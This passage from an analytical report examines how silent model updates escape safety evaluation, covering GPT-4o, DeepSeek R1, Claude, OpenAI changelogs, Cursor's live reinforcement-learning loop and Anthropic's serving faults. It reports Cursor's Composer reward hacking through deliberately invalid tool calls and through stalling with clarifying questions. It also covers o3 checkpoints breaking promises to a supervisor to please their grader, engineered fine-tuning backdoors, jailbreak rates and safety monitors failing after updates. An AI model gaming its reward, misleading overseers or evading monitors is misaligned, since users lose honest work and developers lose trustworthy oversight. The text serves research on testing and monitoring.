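That difference is too small for any single user to detect reliably. Someone would need around a thousand comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 54 per cent win rate from a coin toss at the usual standard of statistical significance. Unsurprisingly, the forum thread is full of contradictory reactions. One user thanked the gods, because the January version had followed instructions so badly that they had looked at competitors. Another had been writing a story with ChatGPT, found the next day that "everything was changed", and asked to go back.

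Small leads add up quickly. A lead of 30 points means odds of about 1.19 to 1 in favour of the new version, so the old version would still win nearly half the time after each update of that size. Each further 30 points multiplies the odds by the same amount. After ten such updates, the lead is 300 points and the odds are about 5.6 to 1, so the latest version would beat the first in about 85 per cent of comparisons. A user who still had both versions could notice that difference within a handful of prompts.

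There is no record of ten GPT-4o updates of this size, so the 300 points are an illustration. The calculation also assumes that human preferences fit a single scale, which is only roughly true. People can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A by as much as the formula predicts.

Changes in rank can mislead in the other direction, by making a fairly small gain look large. Neowin reports that GPT-4o rose from 14th to first in mathematics, from seventh to first on hard prompts and from fifth to first in coding, which looks much more impressive than 54 per cent. The leading models were close together, so a fairly small gain could move a model past a dozen others. Arena also lets models share a rank when it cannot separate them statistically.

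### Is a gain in preference a gain in capability?

Arena measures which answers people like, and a model can become more likeable without gaining new abilities. A 30-point gain may therefore have little to do with the results of safety tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

The objection is correct that Arena voters respond to length and formatting as well as substance, so the site also publishes a ranking that adjusts for them. The March update changed both substance and style. OpenAI described better coding and instruction-following, and also shorter answers with fewer emoji and less formatting. The April update is the clearest example of why preference shouldn't be treated as quality, since users preferred it in OpenAI's own trial.

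Results from Aider can partly separate skill from popularity, because the benchmark scores code by running tests on it, not by votes. On this measure, the March update to GPT-4o was a real gain in capability. The share of exercises solved rose from 27 to 45 per cent, which is about 40 more exercises out of 225 and too many to put down to chance. GPT-4.5, a larger model, also solved 45 per cent, so the updated GPT-4o matched it on this test as well as passing it in popularity.

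The November 2024 update took first place on Arena when it came out, but it solved 18 per cent of Aider's 225 exercises, compared with 23 per cent for the August snapshot. With so few exercises, the five-point drop could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that the model got worse at coding. Together, the two results are decent evidence that people liked the model more without any improvement in its coding. OpenAI had advertised better writing, which Aider doesn't test.

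Preference therefore rose after the November, March and April updates, although one changed the model's style, one greatly improved its skill and one introduced a serious fault. No one can tell these apart from an Arena score alone. The score is still useful because a jump shows that something substantial has changed and that someone should find out what. It is less useful for detecting dangerous skills, since hardly any visitors to Arena ask a model to find a security hole and then check whether the answer works.

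OpenAI probably had better evidence. In its note on the January 2025 update, which left the model's name unchanged, the company claimed gains on GPQA and MATH, two standard tests of science and mathematics, but gave no figures.

### DeepSeek R1-0528

On 28 May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new version of R1, its reasoning model from January, and called it a minor upgrade. The downloadable weights had a date added to their name, R1-0528, but users of DeepSeek's chatbot and API got the new version automatically under the old names.

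DeepSeek's model card has before-and-after scores, so this step is easier to measure than any of GPT-4o's. On the AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for talented American school students, accuracy rose from 70 to 87.5 per cent. That exam has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to about five of them, but other tests agree. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score went from 71.5 to 81 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, it doubled from 8.5 to 17.7 per cent. DeepSeek's figures for Aider's exercises are 53.3 and 71.6 per cent. (Epoch AI has 57 per cent for the January model, so the gain may be a few points smaller than DeepSeek reported.)

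All of this came from more post-training, in which DeepSeek applied additional computing power and improved algorithms to the same base model. The new version also reasons at greater length, using an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000 (a token is a word or a piece of one). Presumably some of the improvement comes from longer reasoning and some from better reasoning, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

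DeepSeek published no safety evaluation with the upgrade. Because the weights were public, anyone could keep both versions and test them. In September 2025 the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported its tests of three DeepSeek models, including both versions of R1. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. But the centre described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the upgrade does not seem to have made refusals worse.

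That is reassuring about the update, but the model is still alarming, because a weak safeguard matters more when the model behind it is more capable, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. For the four months before the report, people who relied on DeepSeek's own publications could learn how much R1 had improved at mathematics, but not whether it had become easier to misuse.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

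Anthropic did something similar, with much more testing, on 22 October 2024, when it released what it called an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same price as the June original. The upgrade raised the model's score from 33.4 to 49 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in software projects. On tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, its score rose from 62.6 to 69.2 per cent on retail tasks and from 36 to 46 per cent on airline tasks.

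The new version could also operate a computer, an ability Anthropic had not offered before. In a public trial, developers could let Claude look at screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. It was clumsy at first, completing 14.9 per cent of tasks on OSWorld, the standard test of this skill, when it worked from screenshots alone. But a model that can operate ordinary software raises questions that don't arise with one that only writes text, and an evaluation from June could not have covered them.

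The unchanged name confused people so much that users started calling the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Claude 3.6". Anthropic skipped that number and named its next model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Programmers had less trouble because each version had its own dated identifier, so they could keep using the June version.

Before the release, the UK and US AI safety institutes (the US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) jointly tested the upgraded model. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and they tried to break its safeguards. They compared it with other models, including the June version, so the results show both how capable the upgraded model is and how much it changed. Anthropic also ran its own tests for catastrophic risks and concluded that its existing precautions were still appropriate.

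The institutes had only a short time to test the model and described their findings as preliminary. They found that jailbreaks routinely got past the safeguards, but the launch went ahead. Their report came out in November, four weeks after the release, so customers could not read it when they switched. Still, outsiders with access to both versions tested this upgrade before the public received it. OpenAI and DeepSeek announced no comparable outside check for GPT-4o's March update or R1-0528.

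### Names and the size of a step

A new name doesn't reliably mark a bigger change. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. According to Quartz (2026), the default model's score on the AIME 2025 maths exam rose from 65.4 to 81.2 per cent. DeepSeek's "minor" upgrade to R1, which kept its name, gained slightly more on the same exam, from a higher starting point.

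| Step | New name? | Test | Before | After | Safety evaluation at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, January to March 2025 | no | Aider | 27% | 45% | none in the note |
| DeepSeek R1, January to May 2025 | date added | AIME 2025 | 70% | 87.5% | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 | no | SWE-bench Verified | 33.4% | 49% | by Anthropic and two governments |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant, 2026 | yes | AIME 2025 | 65.4% | 81.2% | system card |

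Scores from different tests are not comparable, but each of the four steps is large on its own. In OpenAI's case, the new name did come with a system card. OpenAI wrote in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant that the main model to compare it with was GPT-5.3 Instant. That is a clear reference version, except that OpenAI had updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March, so by May the name covered two versions.

Companies have ordinary reasons not to rename a model. Customers don't want to learn a new name every few weeks, and OpenAI fairly described its August 2024 update as "not a new frontier-class model". But if a company publishes safety evaluations only for models with new names, whether out of habit or because regulators require no more, a marketing decision determines which updates outsiders can examine.

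### Counting the updates since GPT-5

OpenAI has also updated GPT-4o's successors without renaming them, in smaller steps as far as anyone can tell. The table below lists changes that OpenAI disclosed to text models in ChatGPT, or to their default instructions or thinking time, where the model kept its name. It leaves out voice, images and new features. The last column shows which of OpenAI's two public logs includes each change, the *ChatGPT release notes* (as of 30 October 2026) or the model release notes used above for GPT-4o.

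| Date | Model | Change | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer personality | ChatGPT |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better responses to users in distress | both |
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Thinking time cut on two settings, and on a third by mistake | both, on 4 February |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational system prompt | both |
| 3 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Another small cut in standard thinking time | both, on 4 February |
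| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice | both |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser phrases | both |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer bullet points | both |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at advice, planning and shopping | ChatGPT |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More reliable facts, more focused answers | ChatGPT |
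| 16 October 2026 | GPT-6 Pro | Faster, better with tools, several agents at once | ChatGPT |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 | Shorter and less flattering answers | model |

That makes twelve changes in just over fourteen months, ten to the GPT-5 series and two to GPT-6. None of the notes gives figures from a safety evaluation, although the 15 August 2025 note describes the result of a sycophancy test in words. OpenAI separately published a full evaluation of the 3 October 2025 update, which leaves eleven changes without published figures, nine of them to the GPT-5 series. The count would be lower if OpenAI published other evaluations that the notes don't link to.

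It would be higher if it included OpenAI's February 2026 increase in the amount of text its Thinking models can handle at once, from 196,000 tokens to 256,000, which could reasonably be counted as a change in what they can do. It could also be higher because it is unclear which of the five new versions behind the API alias chat-latest match entries in the table. For November itself, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, a partly Filipino edition of its release notes, lists no further change of this kind from the 10th to the 13th. Neither does Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the model log that runs to 24 November.

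The model notes omit four of the twelve changes, and the ChatGPT notes omit the last one. Releasebot is useful here because it keeps a dated copy.

Most of these updates affect tone and layout, and it would be unreasonable to demand a full safety evaluation for a change such as fewer bullet points. But OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that because hundreds of millions of people rely on the Instant model every day, "small improvements make a big difference". By the same reasoning, small regressions would also matter a lot.

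Several of the twelve also involve things that safety tests measure. The June 2026 update was meant to make GPT-5.5 Instant adapt more, rather than repeat itself, when users "push back on an answer." Adapting is welcome when the user is right but very close to sycophancy when the user is wrong, and a published test could have shown whether the model distinguishes the two cases. The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Pro, which OpenAI described in a bullet point, changed what the served system can do by letting several agents work on parts of a task in parallel.

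The cuts in thinking time went in the opposite direction, so they probably made GPT-5.2 Thinking somewhat less capable. R1-0528 did nearly twice as much thinking as the earlier R1 and was far better at mathematics, which suggests that thinking time can matter a lot, although better training also contributed. OpenAI gave no scores from before and after its cuts, but it wrote that it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on continuing experiments.

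When OpenAI did offer a comparison, it did not always compare the updated model with its previous version. For the August 2026 update, Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, in which answers with at least one factual error were 68 per cent less common with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Paying users had already had GPT-5.6 Sol for four weeks, so the figure combines the effect of changing models with the effect of the update, and someone who used Sol in July can't tell from it how much their model had improved.

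After the same update, one name covered two versions. ChatGPT used the retuned Sol only for ordinary chats and kept the earlier version in its tools for longer tasks and programming. In October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans and for those who weren't signed in, but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. Anyone who now tests "GPT-6" for sycophancy would need to record which plan they were on.

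OpenAI's August 2025 note on GPT-5 was more informative, because it identified the tests and the reference version and omitted only the numbers. OpenAI wrote that the warmer personality was no more sycophantic than the previous one, according to the internal tests described in the system card. For the October update on users in distress, OpenAI also published numbers, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that compared the new version with the one from 15 August. The addendum came out on 27 October, 24 days after the update began reaching users.

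## Cursor's coding model, retrained every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding model on users' reactions, tests the result and releases it as often as every five hours. At that pace, it could have released more than a hundred versions in the 24 days OpenAI took to publish its evaluation of the October 2025 update. An outside evaluator who needed a week for a thorough test would finish about 33 versions behind, so the test's value would depend on how well its results applied to later versions.

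### How the loop works

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor turns those choices into a reward, using a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

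$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, and otherwise to stay quiet. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower the threshold to 10 per cent and make the tool much pushier. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other parts of the code.)

The method works properly only on reactions to the version currently in training. Once Cursor has changed the weights, the reactions it has collected belong to an older version, so it has to release the new one to get more. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions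 as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands:

1. Cursor serves the current version to people using Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
2. It records how they respond, collecting billions of tokens of interaction.
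3. It converts the responses into reward signals.
4. It adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. It runs the new version through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions from the previous version.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3 per cent faster. Cursor did not say how many versions these gains accumulated over. If there were ten or more, a typical version's improvement would have been too small for any user to notice.

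Cursor tests every version before release, but outsiders can't confirm the same for many of the less frequent updates to ChatGPT. However, Cursor describes the tests only as a check for regressions, and mentions no safety evaluation, no release notes for individual versions and no procedure for restoring an old one. It also compares each version with the one before it, which makes a slow decline easy to miss.

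### Broken tool calls and too many questions

A model trained with reinforcement learning can also earn reward through tricks the developers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Cursor reports two cases.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer received no negative reward for it, as it normally would for failing a task. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

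In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never favored a risky edit over another question, so the share of responses containing edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

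Jackson and colleagues concede that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, since a model can exploit any fault in how the company collects and scores data. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

This is partly right, and Cursor did find both problems. But the reply holds only if the reward measures what users want, and reward hacking shows that it doesn't fully do so. Users also can't object to faults they don't see. If Composer writes working code with a security hole, the user keeps it, and the edit counts as a success. OpenAI had the same problem with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT.

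### Who else trains this way

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by the developers of an open-source training system, calls Tab the first successful use of live reinforcement learning to improve a production service. As of late 2026, no other major developer appears to have described a comparable loop. Cognition, a competitor, still issues named models with published benchmark scores. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's July release solved 42.3 per cent of the tasks on FrontierCode, the company's own test, against 9.4 per cent for the previous model. Cursor's method would presumably spread a gain of that size over a great many updates.

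It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the live training loop, or on which model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in The Batch, describes Composer 2.5 as a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, that Cursor trained further on code and then by reinforcement learning in a simulated environment. Cursor developed its successor, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from real sessions between developers and agents, but a company can also use such recordings in an ordinary training run. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and the website's menu of models still listed Composer that day. By November, the menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok but not Composer.

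Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after release without anyone retraining it from scratch. The memory features in many chatbots instead look up stored text and leave the weights unchanged. A company can delete a harmful document from that stored text, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from the weights. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models and was probably still some way off. Cursor's retraining loop falls between a fixed model and continual learning. The model does not change in the middle of a conversation, and each version stays fixed for a few hours, so Cursor can still identify it, test it and keep a copy.

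The weights that make a model refuse harmful requests aren't separate from the weights that make it useful, so training on one can erode the other. The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant that learns from its users for six months. It picks up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less. Nobody has reported this happening to Composer, but Cursor measures success partly by how rarely users send dissatisfied replies, and refusals can easily provoke them.

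### What a test says about the next version

Test results from before an update apply to the updated model only if the update doesn't change the tested behaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that no amount of questioning the model beforehand can guarantee that the behaviour will stay the same.

They start with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer that the model must not give. A model with weights $\theta$ is aligned, in their narrow sense, if it never produces any of those answers to those questions. Now someone updates it on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$ with one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training, which moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the model's error $L$ on the data:

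$$\theta_{+} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; \mathcal{V}).$$

The model is robust to that update if it still avoids every forbidden answer afterwards, whatever the step size $\alpha$. By the theorem, an aligned model need not be robust, and a tester who sees only questions and answers cannot distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, even with unlimited questions. Both results hold for any non-empty $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{V}$, under mild technical conditions, even if the update data is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden questions.

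The reason is that different weights can compute exactly the same answers and still respond differently to training. A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let its output for an input $x$ be $w_2 w_1 x$, and train two versions on a single example in which the input is 1 and the desired output is 1.1. (The error is half the squared difference, and the step size is 0.1.)

| | Model A | Model B |
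|---|---|---|
| Weights before, $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output for input 1, before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Output for input 1, after | 1.02 | 2.00 |

Before the update, models A and B give the same output for every possible input, so no test could tell them apart. The same small correction then moves A's output slightly in the right direction but doubles B's.

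Bakman and colleagues do the equivalent with matrices. They replace two layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$. The factors $A$ and $A^{-1}$ cancel, so every answer stays the same. If the network has enough spare capacity, they can choose $A$ so that one step on $\mathcal{V}$ produces a particular forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

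These theorems show that fragile models exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The researchers had to create fragility deliberately. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), to behave well at first but badly after one simulated update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then ran real updates on Alpaca and two other datasets. The table shows results for Llama.

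| Model and update | Safe replies to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Recall of supposedly forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, after Alpaca | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after Alpaca | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after Dolly (other instructions) | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Fragile, after GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

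The fragile model looks normal until the update and then fails badly. But the trap works mainly when the update data is similar to the data used to set it, and mathematics problems barely triggered it. It also needs a large enough step. When the researchers made the step ten times smaller, they could not build a convincing trap, because the model already failed the safety tests before the update.

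The ordinary model hardly changed, which is good evidence that ordinary models do not collapse after one small step. But Cursor's updates draw on billions of tokens and continue for as long as the loop runs. The paper cites earlier work in which overtraining a model on as few as ten harmless examples broke its safeguards. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that extreme fragility is common in normal training, but they think milder forms may occur naturally after many harmless updates.

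For Cursor's customers, the result means that a good report on Monday's model cannot by itself guarantee anything about Tuesday's. It is not an argument against testing Tuesday's model directly. A developer also has an advantage that, in the theorem's setting, outside testers lack. Because it holds the weights, it can apply the update privately and examine the updated model before anyone else uses it.

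### Later versions that side with the grader

Testing every version can still miss a problem, because a model can give the right answers for reasons that will stop producing them later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for one such reason. The paper calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically.

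The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of one version of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. No document showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The documents had to show OpenAI's leadership disagreeing with the grader because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users and developers like it too, and follow the preference for their sake.

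The team then gave each copy a programming task that it could not finish without a certain tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The team ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from the same training run and before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
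|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would have scored as the more honest of the two on a test that happened to reward honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model had to either falsify a regulatory report or accept bad consequences.

The team also tested four versions from the same run on harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less when two of those other parties conflicted, so the trend was not simply due to later versions absorbing the documents better. The trend was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on ethical dilemmas and a more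 realistic set of programming exercises. All the results come from versions of one training run that were never products, and most come from short tasks. OpenAI's later safety training may have changed this behavior.

Unlike in o3's training, the reward in Cursor's reinforcement learning comes from users, so what earns reward should match what users want more often. The two still differ where the reward leaves something out, as it did in both of Cursor's cases. Neither case shows that Composer was reward-seeking in this sense, because a model can learn a trick that happens to earn reward without representing the grader at all. But the o3 results suggest that a tendency can grow over a long period of reinforcement learning while results on behaviour tests stay good, and Cursor continues this training for as long as it sells the product.

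In a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers recommend auditing versions for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. Their study of programming style used 36 separately trained copies of each version, which would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle. A company could instead run a smaller audit every week or month.

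### Safety monitors that stop fitting the model

An update can also break the safeguards around a model. Some safety classifiers detect toxic or dangerous content from learned patterns in the model's embeddings or activations, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, rather than from the text it produces. After an update, the same text produces different numbers, so the patterns a classifier learned may no longer match.

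In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this by adding random noise to the embeddings of online comments. They scored classifiers by the chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The noise cut one classifier's score from 85 per cent to about 50. Its average confidence dropped by only 14 per cent, and it was highly confident in 72 per cent of its mistakes, so an operator who watched only confidence would have seen little wrong.

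The paper's own formula for random noise gives a turn of about 31 degrees in the embedding, so the paper is wrong to call the noise tiny and equivalent to a turn of about one degree. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to a vector of length $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, compared with a length of 1 for the embedding itself. The paper also lists the size of the drift in real model updates as unknown. It therefore shows that a classifier can fail quietly, but doesn't show that a small update makes it fail.

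*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) has better evidence because it comes from real updates. Duan trained simple monitors on two small open models, froze the monitors, updated the models in twelve ways and measured the monitors again, which gave 2,520 comparisons. A loss of at least five points on the same ranking measure counted as a big drop. Compressing the model caused a big drop in 1 to 3 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning, further training that changes what a model does, did so in 43 to 54 per cent. Monitors for personal information had big drops most often, in 57 per cent of their comparisons, and monitors related to refusals had them least often, in 8 per cent.

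The damage was usually easy to repair. In most cases the information was still present inside the model, in a slightly different form. In a further set of trials, realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 monitors that needed repair, without anyone having to label new examples. A company could probably automate such a repair and run it at every release. It would first have to treat each round of training as a reason to check its monitors, as Duan recommends. (Cursor's posts don't mention monitors of this kind. Five hours of live training may also shift a model much less than Duan's fine-tuning did.)

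### Limits on drift, update logs and continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible rules for models that learn after release, and admits that none is fully developed.

One is the limit on drift described earlier, which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved too far from its tested state. This is sensible, but its usefulness depends on how one measures distance. Distance between weights is a poor choice, as the two-weight models above show. A and B are about nine units apart before the update and behave identically. The update then moves B by a tenth of a unit and doubles its output. A useful limit would need to measure changes in behaviour on a fixed set of tests. Even then it would miss a change like the one in o3, unless the tests varied what the model believes about its grader.

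Update logs are the easiest of the proposals to adopt, because Cursor must already know which version it is serving and which data produced it. If a log recorded these along with the reward in use and the test results, an investigator could trace a fault to the week it began. This would have helped with the clarifying questions, where the reward caused a problem that built up over time. But a log would not prevent faults by itself, and a complete one would contain customers' private code, so regulators and outside researchers would probably see only a summary.

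Under continuous certification, regulators would permanently monitor the model's behaviour as it changed, instead of approving it once. Given the Hair-Trigger theorem, something like this is necessary if a certificate is to cover the model people are using. But testers are users too, and if the company trains on their sessions, the model may learn to do well on the tests in particular. The company can avoid this by excluding testers' accounts from the training data, but then it has to know who the testers are, and they may prefer to stay anonymous.

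The Oxford group hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, will eventually make the checks require little effort. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and might see them weaken before the behaviour changed. Duan's results are mildly encouraging because they suggest these signals tend to move rather than disappear. But today's methods mostly describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through thousands of updates.

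### Small steps, quickly reversed

Cursor's defenders could reasonably say that this is more than the problem requires. The usual argument for frequent releases is strongest here, because an update based on five hours of data is small and a better version can follow the same day. Users of this programming tool also check much of its work, and the measured gains were a few per cent.

This is convincing for sudden faults. A version that crashes or writes obviously bad code will annoy people immediately, and Cursor can withdraw it. A faulty version would still reach many people, because Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. It would handle about 25 to 33 million of them in the 1.5 to 2 hours before the next version was ready, although programmers can ignore its suggestions.

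Gradual faults are harder to reverse. If a fault develops over thirty versions, reverting one version removes about a thirtieth of it, and reverting further requires knowing when the fault began. Cursor fixed both of its reward-hacking cases by changing the reward and continuing to train. That was probably the right decision, but it meant the fixes depended on engineers finding the cause rather than on a quick rollback.

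Fast retraining also helps only when bad effects show up quickly. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, which suits a five-hour cycle, but a security hole may stay hidden for months. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. It hopes the feedback will be clearer because people will be judging finished work, but each cycle will bring less feedback. The company would then have to lengthen the cycle or train on reactions to older versions of the model. Cursor says training on older reactions raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

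## Anthropic's reports on unnoticed changes in Claude

A company can reverse a bad update quickly only if someone notices it. In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of a period when Claude got worse and the company took weeks to work out why. The two accounts cover six changes, none of which involved new weights. The changes lasted from four days to almost five weeks.

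### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, including Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and runs the models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Answers are supposed to be equally good whichever chips are used. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed work across its servers made the error far more common, and on 31 August it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same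 wrong server, so one user could get a long run of poor answers while another saw nothing unusual. The error barely affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

On 25 August a configuration mistake on the Google chips began to corrupt some answers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English reply or made obvious syntax errors in code. This lasted until 28 August on Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September on Sonnet 4. In *Anthropic status*, Willison (2025) mentions an earlier company notice about a 56.5-hour fault on the same two Opus models. That was probably the same fault, and if so, Anthropic removed it from Opus several days before removing it from Sonnet.

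The remaining fault was in how Claude chooses words. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. Because of a compiler bug, this method sometimes discarded the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first.

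In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it happened to hide this deeper bug too. They removed the workaround on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. The bug then came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower, and warned that the fix might also change results a little at some settings.

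Anthropic announced a fix for this bug before it had found every affected model. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company declared the bug resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 on 9 September, then added three days later that Opus 3 had it as well.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints about any popular product. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It also had no good way to connect online complaints with recent server changes, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change.

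Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout, but they didn't detect the problems users were describing. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach a correct answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. I think most people would want to keep those rules, even though they slowed the investigation.

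Averaging makes such faults harder still to see. If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests and lowers the success rate on those requests by $d$, the overall success rate falls by only

$$\Delta = f \times d.$$

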